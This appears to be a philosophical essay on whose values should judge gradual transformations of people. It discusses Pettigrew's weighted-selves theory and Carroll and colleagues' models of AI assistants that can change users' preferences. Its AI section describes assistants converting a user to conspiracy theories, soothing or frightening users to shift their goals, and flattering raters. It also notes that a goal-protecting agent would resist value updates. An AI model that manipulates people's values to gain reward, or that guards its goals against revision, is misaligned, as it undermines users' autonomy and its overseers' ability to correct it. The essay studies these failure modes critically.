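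Odysseus's ropes are easier to justify than Gandhi's fence. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He begged to be let loose while they sang, but he presumably approved of the ropes again once the ship had passed. If Gandhi took all the pills, no later Gandhi would ever wish that someone had stopped him, so only his earlier wishes can justify the fence.

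Where to put a fence is partly arbitrary, since nothing special happens between the fifth pill and the sixth. Alexander describes playing a computer game late at night and wanting to be in bed by midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem harmless. But if he treats midnight as the only limit he is likely to respect, he has to choose between stopping now and playing all night, so he stops. Midnight works better than 12:10 because it stands out. In a gradual move to uploading, the point that stands out is giving up the body, and a fence there would leave people at stage 3, which scores +3 by stage 0's values. A fence at stage 2 would be better by those values, but people might find it harder to agree on how much thinking in computers was too much.

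A fence for a whole population also needs enough people to defend it. Alexander imagines a country where 49% of people are atheists who hate religion, and 51 small religions have 1% each. The Zoroastrians dislike the Taoists, so they don't object when the government bans Taoism, or when it bans Sikhism and Jainism. The remaining religions now have 48% between them, so the atheists can ban any of them. Nobody changed their values, but the religions would have been safer if they had agreed from the start to defend one another.

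### What a fence keeps out

Fences also block learning. This does no harm in the five-stage example, where everyone already knows what every life is like, but real people may find out that something they dreaded is good. Volokh gives the example of a market in human organs. People who oppose one might change their minds after seeing a limited market work well, and he notes that some would call this learning and others desensitization. The change could be a sensible response to evidence, or the sight of grateful patients might have led them to underestimate the moral harm.

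He also describes a slippery slope whose outcome many people welcome. The Vermont legislature legalized adoption by same-sex couples and banned discrimination against gay people. The state's supreme court later cited those laws when it ruled that same-sex couples were entitled to the benefits of marriage. Some people had earlier dismissed as nonsense the fear that a hate-crime law would lead to gay marriage, but those who opposed the law for that reason had a point. If they had stopped this progression, they would also have prevented what others regard as one of the clearest moral advances of recent decades.

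Volokh thinks people should accept a first step that may lead others to support something they themselves oppose if they have some reason to doubt their opposition and are fairly confident that whatever persuades the others would persuade them too. The people at stage 0 could use the same test to decide where to put a fence. Someone who dreads brain implants only because she has never met anyone with one should probably leave the option open, since watching other people use them for a few years may settle the matter. She has less reason to leave it open if the implants themselves would make her like them, because her successors at stage 2 would then have been persuaded by something that would not have persuaded her.

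One compromise would be to leave the key with people who stay at stage 0. They could watch how the others lived, hear their arguments, and open the fence if they were convinced, all without taking the pills. Their attitudes might still shift just from getting used to the sight, but probably less than if they had crossed themselves. The drawback is that the people at stage 2 would need permission to change from people who no longer understood them very well. They would have the same complaint as Parfit's landowner and the generations that Jefferson wanted to free from their ancestors' laws.

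## Giving weight to the values of every stage

A fence lets people at stage 0 overrule everyone after them, and without one, people at each later stage do as they like. A compromise would be to count the values of every stage and let none decide alone. Pettigrew develops this idea for individual lives in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person as a group of her past, present and future selves. Her present self decides for the group, and should choose the option with the highest weighted average of all these selves' utilities.

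His main example is Aneri, who has job offers as a police officer and as a conservation officer. She values conformity only a little more than self-direction, so conservation suits her better. She scores it at 5 and police work at 3. But people tend to take on the values of their workplace. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity much more and would score police work at 10. If she chose conservation, her values would stay as they are. Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives weight α to her present self and 1 − α to her future self. The police job then scores 3α + 10(1 − α), and conservation scores 5 whatever α is. She should join the police if α is below 5/7. Turning the job down would make sense only if she gave her present values at least two and a half times as much weight as her future ones.

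### The solutions he rejects

Pettigrew first considers three ways to do without an average. One is to say that Aneri's values never really change, because all along she wants to be in situations she approves of at the time. Pettigrew accepts this kind of explanation for his ice cream on Monday and Friday, but sees two problems with extending it to everything. Suppose a writer longs to have finished a novel but doesn't enjoy writing, and knows that she will stop caring about the novel once it is done. She would never have something she valued at the time, so on this approach she shouldn't start, yet Pettigrew thinks it would be quite rational for her to write it. The approach also makes changing one's values too easy. It implies that Aneri should join the police however much her values would change, provided that the job would satisfy the new ones better than conservation satisfies her present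 ones.

Krister Bykvist had made a related proposal in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), which Pettigrew says comes closest to his own project. Bykvist considers someone who knows that if he marries he will prefer to be single, and that if he stays single he will prefer to be married. He argues that how a person would have felt about a life he never leads is irrelevant to what is prudent for him to do. The man should therefore set aside the envy he would feel either way, and compare how he would feel about marriage as a husband with how he would feel about single life as a bachelor. This removes a distraction, but the answer depends entirely on comparing the feelings of two different selves. In the five-stage example, people at every stage score their own life at 0, so we can't apply Bykvist's idea without knowing whether one stage's 0 is as good as another's.

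A second solution is to defer to the values a person would like to have. Someone who enjoys reality television may wish she enjoyed Handel instead. Pettigrew objects that such wishes can change along with the tastes they concern, so that a new parent both prefers parenthood and is pleased to prefer it. We would then have to ask which of her wishes about her values should count, and appealing to wishes about those wishes could raise the same question endlessly. He also sees no reason why the television viewer's wish should override her taste, since she could equally come to accept that taste. Strohmaier (2021), reviewing the book in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, suggests that this solution deserves more than three pages, especially as higher-order utilities reappear later in the book. That seems fair, because a person's ideals are largely wishes of this kind.

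The third solution assumes that there is one objectively correct set of utilities, which Pettigrew finds implausible.

### Why he averages utilities

The simplest approach is to combine the selves' rankings of the options, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of doing so can meet three modest conditions at once. The combined ranking should place one option above another if every self does, no single self's ranking should always prevail, and the combined ranking of any two options should depend only on how the selves rank those two. Utilities contain more information than rankings, and a weighted average of them can meet all three conditions if the weights are fixed in advance and no self has all the weight.

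Members of a group can also agree for incompatible reasons. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which could be a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura would score the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75% sure it is the biography. Noni's scores are reversed, and she is 75% sure it is the drama. For each of them, seeing the film has an expected utility of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 and staying at home has a utility of 0, so both want to go. But each is hoping for the film the other would hate. Averaging their utilities for each film gives (3 − 5)/2 = −1 either way, so as a group they should stay at home.

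Pettigrew therefore averages the selves' utilities but not their beliefs. All the selves want their beliefs to be accurate, and a person's present credences should already take account of what she knows about her past and future opinions. But in the film example, if Maura and Noni describe the outcome only as "seeing *Washington*", each gives it a utility of 1, and the average favours going. To stop the answer from depending on the description, he requires the decision-maker to describe outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any of the selves will ever care about. This may be possible for one career choice, but people at stage 0 would probably lack the concepts to describe everything that matters to uploads.

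He argues for using an average because a compromise should be no further from the members' views than it has to be. Omar, Pepijn and Quentin score going to the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and playing darts at 6, 9 and 3. A compromise of 6 for the cinema and 4 for darts is closer to all three of them than a compromise of 6 and 1. If we plot the three friends as points on a graph, their weighted averages fill the triangle between them. Any compromise outside the triangle is further from all three friends than some compromise inside it, while no other compromise is closer to all three than one inside the triangle.

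The argument assumes that we should measure the distance between people's values in a straight line, an assumption Pettigrew derives from five conditions. Even if we grant these conditions, the argument shows only that the compromise should lie somewhere in the triangle. This includes the corners, where one member gets all the weight. The argument therefore can't rule out the initial and final standpoints, which are extreme cases of weighted averages.

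### Putting different selves on one scale

Averaging the utilities of a person's different selves makes no sense unless they are measured on the same scale. One proposal is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. Pettigrew imagines Michael, who keeps thinking up more horrible tortures. Each new worst outcome is scored 0, which raises the score of everything between it and the best outcome. The proposal therefore implies that a lemon ice cream becomes more valuable to Michael just because he has imagined something dreadful.

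Another proposal, which the philosopher Jacob Ross made for comparing moral theories, is to find two outcomes whose value hasn't changed and use them to line up the scales. But no complete outcome has kept its old score for Aneri. Once she is a police officer, she scores every life in the police higher than she did before and every other life lower. She may like chocolate ice cream exactly as much as before, but a complete outcome includes her career as well as her ice cream.

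Pettigrew's own solution is to compare differences. Aneri might judge that her score for a particular life as an officer has risen by as much as the gap between her earlier scores for two particular lives. Two such judgments would be enough to fix both the size of a unit and the position of zero. To make them, she only needs to know whether one gap is as large as another, not how strong any desire is in absolute terms.

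Someone who remembers how she used to feel can reasonably be asked to make this comparison. But Aneri needs it before she accepts the job, and she could make it only afterwards. Over a chain lasting centuries, nobody would remember life at both ends. People at stage 4 could at best compare themselves with stage 0 through records, or through a series of comparisons between neighbouring stages, each with its own errors.

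### Choosing without knowing what it is like

L. A. Paul objects that people often can't know the utilities such a calculation needs. If becoming a parent teaches people things they couldn't have learned otherwise, someone who has never had a child can't know how much he would value being a parent.

Pettigrew replies that he can treat his own future utility as another uncertain fact about the world. Suppose 10% of parents score parenthood at 10, 60% score it at 3, and 30% score it at −12. If he has no reason to think himself unusual, his expected utility for being a parent is 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8, and he can compare this with his utility for remaining child-free. Paul thinks choosing this way would be inauthentic, because Pettigrew would be using statistics about other people to settle a question he should answer for himself. Pettigrew answers that he would be consulting other parents to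 learn about his own values, unlike someone who adopts the majority's moral opinions to avoid thinking.

The philosopher Sarah Moss also objects that people should act on probabilities only if these amount to knowledge, and that the figures for parents in general may be misleading about, say, gay men who adopt. Pettigrew thinks that a justified estimate is enough, and points out that a doctor who relies on the results of a drug trial is in the same position.

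I think his replies work for parenthood, where there are millions of parents to ask. They help much less with a change that nobody has made. People at stage 0 have no statistics about uploads, so any figure they used for how much an upload values her life would be a guess.

### Weighing the five stages

In the five-stage example, everyone knows everyone else's scores, so we can set these difficulties aside. The table combines the scores for stopping at each stage in three ways. The top row adds up the scores that people at all five stages give to a life, so each stage has equal weight. The middle row averages the scores from only the stages that come to exist. If people stop at stage 2, for example, we average the scores that people at stages 0, 1 and 2 give to life at stage 2. The bottom row gives stage 0 a weight of 0.8 and each other stage 0.05.

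| How the stages count | Stop at 0 | Stop at 1 | Stop at 2 | Stop at 3 | Stop at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five equally (total) | −130 | −65 | −20 | +5 | **+10** |
| Only stages that come to exist (average) | 0 | +2.5 | **+3.67** | +3.5 | +2 |
| Mostly stage 0 (weighted average) | −6.5 | +0.5 | **+3.5** | +2.5 | −2.5 |

Weighting the values of all five stages equally favours going all the way to stage 4, largely because people at later stages dislike the earlier ones so much. Some of those people would never exist if the chain stopped early, so it is odd to give them a say. If we count two more possible stages, 5 and 6, the best place to stop becomes stage 5, even though nobody would then live at stage 6.

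The middle row is closest to Pettigrew's method, because he averages over only the selves that exist in each possible future. On that row, stage 2 is the best stopping point, but its lead is small and depends on counting each stage once. If people settled permanently at the stage where they stopped, we might want to count that stage twice. Stopping at stage 3 would then score 14/5 = 2.8, slightly more than the 11/4 = 2.75 for stopping at stage 2.

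The middle row also depends on where each stage's scale has its zero. Suppose uploads are much happier than anyone else, so that we should add 10 to every score they give. Stopping at stage 4 would then average 4 instead of 2, and would beat stopping at stage 2. The ranking in the top row would not change, because every total would rise by 10. Pettigrew needs to match zeros as well as units because, when the choice determines which selves will exist, a shift in one self's scale raises the scores of some options and not others.

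The best stopping point depends on how much weight stage 0 gets. If the other four stages share the rest equally, it is stage 4 when stage 0 has less than 0.3 of the weight, stage 3 when it has between 0.3 and 0.7, and stage 2 when it has more than 0.7, which is also what people at stage 0 would choose if they had all the weight. Someone who already favours one of these outcomes can find weights that support it. Averaging therefore doesn't settle whose values should judge the change, because someone still has to decide how much weight each stage gets.

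### What should set the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality requires the weights to add up to one, and very little more. He suggests considerations that a person might take into account, most drawn from Parfit's work on what connects the different parts of a life. We share more memories, beliefs and values with some of our past and future selves than with others, and it is reasonable to give those selves more weight. He rejects a requirement to weigh all one's selves equally, because it could alienate the person deciding from her own choice.

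Weights based on closeness change as the person changes. Suppose people at each stage give their own values a weight of 0.8 and the values of each of the other stages 0.05. People at stage 0 would plan to stop at stage 2. But once they reached stage 2, staying there would score −1 and going on to stage 4 would score 5, so they would abandon the plan. Economists often regard such reversals as irrational because others could exploit a person who makes them. Pettigrew thinks they make a person exploitable but not irrational. Even if he is right, people at stage 0 would still need a way to keep themselves from going past stage 2.

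Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that this freedom limits the theory's practical use. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Fernando can commit 10% of his pension to charity now, but knows that when he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should make the commitment, which could be justified by giving more weight to selves closer to his present one. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will later want to give to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it would be at least reasonable to give more weight to Fernanda's later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but only because it allows almost any choice of weights. Burri still recommends the book, since she doubts that any work in decision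 theory could do much better.

Weights also affect Pettigrew's proposed test for nudges, which uses the weighted average instead of later approval. In his first adoption case, parenthood scores 8 beforehand and 128 afterwards, which average 68 with equal weights. A child-free life would stay at 12, so a nudge towards adopting would pass. In the second case, parenthood scores 128 beforehand and 12 afterwards, which average 70, while the child-free life scores 120. That nudge would fail, although he would have approved of it both before and after.

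The second result is a clear improvement. The first is less comfortable, because the government would still be pushing him towards something he doesn't want, and his present values would need about 97% of the weight to prevent it. It is also unclear who should choose the weights. Pettigrew discusses someone who pays £140 a month into his pension rather than £200 because he cares little about his retired self. A nudge to pay more would serve his own ends if this neglect is a mistake, but not if it is simply one of his priorities. If officials set the weights for him, they are deciding how much he should care about each part of his life.

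### Whether past values still count

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide what to do for oneself partly based on what one wanted ten years ago. R. M. Hare gave the example of a classics graduate who had longed as a small boy to drive trains. If someone now offers him a job as a train driver, should his old ambition count in favour of taking it?

In the five-stage example, suppose that only the values of stages that come to exist count. People who have reached stage 2 should stop there if they still count the values of stages 0 and 1. If they count only the values of stage 2 and later stages, stopping at stage 2 scores 0, stopping at stage 3 averages 2.5, and going on to stage 4 averages 3.67, so they should continue to the end.

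Pettigrew argues that past values sometimes count. He imagines Blandine, who spent years wanting to be a musician and gave up evenings with friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study physics. Without her earlier sacrifices she wouldn't have her university place, so he thinks it reasonable for her to give her former ambition some weight. He compares her to a young woman whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her. Most of us would think it reasonable for the granddaughter to take her grandmother's wishes into account.

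He also argues that someone who has justly benefited from another's sacrifice owes some weight to that person's preferences, and that the same holds between a person's earlier and later selves. A greater sacrifice creates a greater debt. Nothing is owed if the person made the sacrifice as an investment, expecting repayment, which prevents people from creating obligations by doing unwanted favours. Hare's small boy made no sacrifices to become a train driver, so on this view the graduate can ignore him. People at stage 2 might owe something to people at stage 0 if earlier generations had gone without to develop stage 2's treatments and implants.

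People with dementia may lose their values without ever reconsidering them. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, describes Mr Amato, who used to care about privacy and propriety but now walks half-dressed around his care home without minding. Some philosophers hold that his old values can't affect what is good for him now. Others would let them count only once he has lost the ability to value or care about anything. Franklin-Hall assesses each value separately. If Mr Amato can still understand what he used to care about and why, but no longer cares, he has changed his mind and the old value no longer counts. If he can't understand this, he hasn't revised the value, and it still stands as his last verdict.

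Franklin-Hall's test separates uploads who have revised a value from uploads who can no longer understand it. An upload has revised the value of holding one's children if they remember perfectly well why people wanted to do it, have thought about it, and no longer feel the need. An upload who finds the desire as baffling as we would find a bat's pleasures has not. By this test, the values of stage 0 would keep some force at stage 4 if the people there had merely become unable to understand them, but not if people had understood and rejected them, even if the earlier changes had made the rejection inevitable.

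### From one person's selves to different people

The uploads probably won't be the same people as those at stage 0, and Pettigrew's theory concerns a single life. But he often argues from cases involving several people, and one of them resembles a series of generations. A kidnapper holds a group of people and lets them take turns making decisions. Pettigrew thinks each should take the others' preferences into account when her turn comes, whatever they have done for her. Generations also take turns, except that the earlier ones never get another turn.

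Pettigrew's principle about sacrifice also applies between people, but it would give little support to the Roman senator who wanted to preserve slavery, because an unjust benefit creates no debt to those who provided it. Pettigrew adds that people who have benefited from harm to others owe weight to the preferences of those harmed, which he uses to explain why present-day people might owe reparations for the slave trade. On this view, the Romans' successors should give weight to what the enslaved wanted. That seems right, but we reach it by using our own idea of justice, which the senator would have disputed, to decide which past values count.

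Averaging across people also raises a problem that averaging across one life doesn't. When Aneri gives up some of what she values now for her future self, she will be there to enjoy the result. But if people at stage 0 accept a world they dislike because later people will love it, they get nothing in return. John Rawls made this objection to utilitarianism, which he said applies to a whole society the reasoning one person uses to make trade-offs within her own life.

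We would also have to decide whether to count stages or people. If each stage has one vote, a few thousand survivors of a disaster would have as much say as the billions before them. If each person has one vote, uploads could outvote every earlier generation by copying themselves.

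## What an AI would do if told to serve each standpoint

Pettigrew can leave the choice of weights to the person making the decision, but the designers of an AI assistant have to give it a goal before it starts, and that goal has to settle whose values count. The assistant may also be able to change the values it is supposed to serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues worked out what an assistant would do under eight different goals.

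Their first example is Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. The assistant is then in much the same position as the wife of Parfit's Russian, except that it can also influence Alice. If its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging. Alice then eats badly and is truly content, though the Alice who first asked for help would be horrified.

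### A model in which the judge can change

Researchers usually model an agent that acts over time with a Markov decision process. The agent acts, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score.

Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a set of them, one for each "cognitive state" θ that the person could be in. If s_t is the state of the world at step t, θ_t the person's cognitive state and a_t the assistant's action, then

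T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

is the probability of each combination of next world and next cognitive state. A single action can therefore change the world, the person or both. Write R(θ, t) for the score that the person in cognitive state θ would give to what happens at step t. She can score steps that she lives through in a different cognitive state, just as people at stage 0 can score life at stage 4. A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as values, because existing methods for learning what people want can't cleanly separate them.

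If one policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the assistant can follow it, and nobody needs to decide whose values count. If there is no such policy, the situation is *normatively ambiguous*.

### Bob and Derek

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but he would come to believe them if his assistant showed them to him. The table gives his scores for one step.

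| What the assistant does | Score by Bob's original values | Score by Bob's values as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | +10 | −100 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

Under his original values, Bob wants the assistant never to show him this material, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, but under his later values he wants it to always show it to him. No policy is best under both sets of values, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

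Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He won't pursue it unless his assistant motivates him. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and score it at −10 a step.

The example is adapted from Parfit's own life. In *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), he says that between the ages of 7 and 24 he most wanted to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. He did stop, though he thought no less of poetry. He asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and expects most people to find it hard to believe that it does. Derek comes to hate what he once wanted, rather than just losing interest as Parfit did, so serving his old ambition is worse for him.

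### The eight objectives

In the formulas below, Σ adds up the scores for every step in the period the assistant plans for. θ_0 is the person's cognitive state at the start of that period, and θ_H is their state at the end.

| Objective | What the assistant maximizes | What it does to Bob | What it does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ_0, t) | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
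| Final reward | Σ R(θ_H, t) | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step |
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θ_t, t) | Converts him, given three steps or more | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | R(θ_t, t) for the present step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ R(θ, t), averaged over the θ he would probably have at step t if the assistant did nothing | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
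| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θ_t, t), but only with policies that leave his development as it would have been | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ_P, t), where the designers choose θ_P | Depends on θ_P | Depends on θ_P |
| Unanimous improvement | No single sum; every θ must score the policy at least as high as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

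### Serving the initial values

An assistant judged only by a person's original values can still have reason to change them, as Derek's case shows. The best policy by his original values is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him, however unhappy he becomes. Gandhi needs his later self to share his goals, but the assistant doesn't need Derek to keep his, because it can keep pushing him.

An assistant may change what a person wants in order to satisfy what they originally wanted. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. His assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but he now scores this at −5 because he is anxious and still missing his target.

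The same objective can also trap people. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his values, the assistant will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. In another example, a cooking game, players come to like whatever task they do. A robot serving a player who cares only about carrying plates would stop him from picking up an onion, even when picking it up would raise the score, in case he came to like it.

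Parfit imagines a man who pays for fifty years into a fund to save Venice and then stops caring about the city. He thinks the man can reasonably ignore the old desire if he has changed his mind about what is worth wanting. The case is harder if his interest simply moved elsewhere. An assistant told to serve his initial values would keep paying in both cases, because that instruction doesn't depend on why he stopped caring.

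### Serving the final or present values

Under the final reward, the assistant converts Bob even if it has only one step, because he will score that step at +100 afterwards, compared with +10 if it leaves him alone. The assistant keeps Derek writing until the last step and then lets him stop, which restores his ambition. He therefore looks back on the whole period as someone who always wanted to be a poet, and he approves of every step he hated at the time.

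Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective. A rater judges an answer by the opinions she holds after reading it, so the chatbot may learn to flatter her or hide information. The comparison depends on several simplifying assumptions, including that each word of the answer can shift her view.

The real-time reward scores each step by the values the person has at the time. If Bob's assistant has two steps, converting him scores −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. With three steps, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, and the gap grows by 90 with every further step. The paper proves a general version for changes that can't be undone: if the person's average score would be higher after the change than it could be without it, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will make the change. The paper also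 argues that recommender systems trained to maximize long-run engagement have roughly this objective.

If the original Bob can lower his score for conversion enough to outweigh many later steps, the converted Bob can raise his in reply, and the two can go on doing this indefinitely. This weakens the defence of the verdict on Bob that says he would have scored conversion far below −100 if he really hated the prospect.

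A more serious problem is that the assistant can end up doing what neither version of a person wants. Suppose a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, but once influenced, he scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions of him would rather be left alone. Over ten steps, leaving him alone scores 50, while influencing him nine times and then stopping scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. An assistant that maximizes the total would therefore influence him.

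Looking only one step ahead keeps the AI from converting Bob, but it doesn't prevent all influence. A one-step recommender will show a user clickbait because she clicks on it now, even though it makes her trust the recommendations less later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this. But a recommender that plans further ahead could learn slower ways to influence her, such as getting her addicted.

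### Natural development and privileged values

The natural shifts reward uses the values a person would have developed without the assistant, which avoids freezing his values. But Derek would have kept his ambition, so the assistant still makes him a poet. The constrained version forbids the assistant from changing his natural development at all. This protects Derek, but it would also rule out a tutor or therapist who helped people to want better things.

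Designers could instead choose the reward function they think is correct and have the assistant serve that. This works if they choose well. Choosing Bob's original values protects him, but choosing Derek's original ambition makes him miserable. Carroll and colleagues place coherent extrapolated volition in this group, though nobody may ever reach the values it refers to.

### Improvements that every self accepts

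The last objective, which the authors call ParetoUD, lets the assistant influence someone only if none of the selves he could become would rather it had done nothing. If EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π according to θ, the assistant may use π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ.

Among the policies that pass, it must choose a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good according to every θ and better according to at least one.

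Doing nothing always meets the condition, and often nothing else does, because a policy fails if it is worse than doing nothing by the values of even one possible self. Bob's assistant loses 110 points by his original values each time it shows him a conspiracy theory, and no gain by his later values can make up for that. The condition does allow some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor thinks that remaining stuck is the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore encourage either career, but the condition gives it no way to choose between them.

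In the five-stage example, suppose an AI could decide where the chain stops, and that humanity would stay at stage 0 without it. People at every stage score life at stages 1, 2 and 3 above life at stage 0, so all three pass. Stage 4 fails because people at stage 0 object. Everyone also prefers stage 2 to stage 1, which leaves stages 2 and 3. But if humanity would drift to stage 4 without the AI, people at stage 4 would veto stopping anywhere earlier, so the objective that looked most protective would forbid the AI to prevent the drift.

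This makes it important to know what would happen without the AI, which can be hard to define. A recommender system always has to show something, so it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean.

A person's selves can also agree on a bad change. In Pettigrew's second adoption case, ParetoUD would have the assistant push the man into adopting, although he would value his life far less afterwards. In the reverse example, the assistant influences a man for 185 points against the wishes of both his selves. Carroll and colleagues treat that example as a reason to respect the selves' agreement, while Pettigrew treats his as a reason to consider more than agreement. The disagreement depends on whether we can compare one self's scores with another's. If we can't, neither the 185 points nor the fall in the adopter's score is meaningful.

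### The same numbers in a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energized, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is too tired to want it.

Diana's numbers are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would still want the trainer to nudge her, or would at least be less sure than in Bob's case that it shouldn't. If it is right to nudge her and wrong to convert Bob, no formula that uses only the scores and the effects of actions can give the right answer in both cases. A defender of the formulas can reply that the model leaves out something relevant, such as whether the person's new beliefs are true. The paper accepts that its argument relies partly on such omissions,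 but doubts that designers could include everything relevant in practice.

The paper concludes that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful in many settings. Designers will have to choose between helping only where every self agrees and deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable. The examples are tiny and the numbers invented, so they show that each objective can fail, not how often it would. The analysis also assumes that the assistant knows every reward function and how each arises, which is much more than a real assistant would know. The problem occurs even then, so better data alone wouldn't remove it. The paper still ends with cautious optimism, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without having a theory of how to do it.

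### Scoring the future by today's people

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, had already proposed a version of the initial standpoint for a whole population. In 2001 he had suggested rewarding AI systems for signs of human happiness, such as facial expressions. He later recognized that such a system might alter people so that they displayed more happiness. His remedy was to separate the time of the outcome from the time of the judgment. The AI builds a model of each person as they are now, lets the model explore a simulation of a possible future, and asks it for a score between 0 and 1. It then averages the scores:

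U(future) = (1/N) × Σ (score that person d, as they are today, gives to d's life in that future)

An AI told to serve the values people held before the transformation gains nothing by rewiring someone's brain to make them easier to please, because it still judges by the values that person had before the rewiring. It also gains nothing by creating new people who are easily satisfied, because it counts only the values of people alive today.

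This removes one motive for changing people, but Derek and Charlie show that others remain. If people today would score a future highly, and the AI can bring that future about only by making its inhabitants miserable about it, the formula may still favour that future. To prevent this, people today would have to notice the misery in the simulation and care about it.

Hibbard also saw that fixed values would become outdated. He asks whether we would want our world run according to the "human prejudices of past centuries", which is the objection to the Roman senator. His AI therefore relearns people's values at regular intervals. The designers have to build in these updates, because an agent that protects its present goals wouldn't choose them.

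The updates bring back the stepwise standpoint. In the five-stage example, an AI serving people at stage 0 would plan to stop at stage 2, but if it relearned their values after each step, it would keep moving the stopping point and end at stage 4. Similarly, in Carroll and colleagues' example, once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, asking him again only confirms that he wants to remain one.

### Work since 2024

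*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that some people's moral preferences shifted between sessions. In two groups, choices became more predictable and depended on fewer features of each case. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI should follow their later choices, or they may have stopped weighing all the information, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. As with Bob and Diana, the designers can't tell which from the choices alone, so they need to know what caused the change.

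*Constructive Alignment* (2026) questions the idea that a person has a single set of preferences at each moment. On this view, people's preferences come in layers, some more lasting or more abstract than others, and they form partly through interaction with the AI. Alice's lasting commitment to her health and her wish for a burger tonight would then be different layers of what she wants now. This makes her case easier to describe, because a request for fast food needn't mean that she has abandoned her commitment. It helps less if the assistant has talked her out of the commitment, since she no longer has the preference that would have counted against the result.

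Carroll and colleagues suggested that their model could also describe the changing preferences of a whole society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines how, in a population, the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the structure of social networks and differences between people. Drawing on earlier work, it describes a danger that doesn't arise with a single user. A system's recommendations can end up in the data that developers use to train later versions, which makes users more alike and serves them less well. Hibbard's AI could face the same difficulty each time it relearned humanity's values, because some of those values might result from its own earlier influence.

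## What the original selves would endorse if better informed

An AI that keeps relearning people's values may adopt changes that it caused, while one that sticks to their original values will also preserve the mistakes in those values. Another option is to judge changes by what people at stage 0 would want if they had full information, reasoned clearly and had as much time to reflect as they needed. If they would approve of a change under those conditions, it has their *idealized endorsement*, even if they actually dread it.

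People already reason like this about ordinary choices. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. He also imagines having no desire for pineapple, although he would love it if he tried it. In both cases, informed desires are a better guide to what is good for the person than actual ones. Informed desires would also be a better standard than the Roman senator's actual values, at least if he approved of slavery because of false beliefs about the slaves.

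### Advisers and examples

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by a method he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the relevant facts, and her desire is rational if it survives. Someone's longing for a glamorous career might fade as she keeps picturing an ordinary working day. Brandt excluded praise, punishment and the prestige of other people so that she would respond only to the facts.

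But an informed person may want things that would be useless to an uninformed one, or not want things the uninformed one needs. A tourist who knew everything about a city wouldn't want the map that the actual tourist needs. Peter Railton avoids this problem in *Moral Realism* (1986) by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear liquids.

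Philosophers distinguish an *ideal adviser*, whose wishes for the actual person count, from an *ideal example*, whose wishes for itself count. Michael Smith illustrates the difference with a man who has just lost a game of squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. His ideal self isn't angry and would shake hands. If the actual man tried that, he would lash out as soon as he got close, so an ideal adviser would tell him to leave the court. Similarly, an enhanced version of someone at stage 0 might want to spend its own days on mathematics that nobody at stage 0 can follow. As an adviser, it would have to ask whether that life would be good for someone who still has the values of stage 0.

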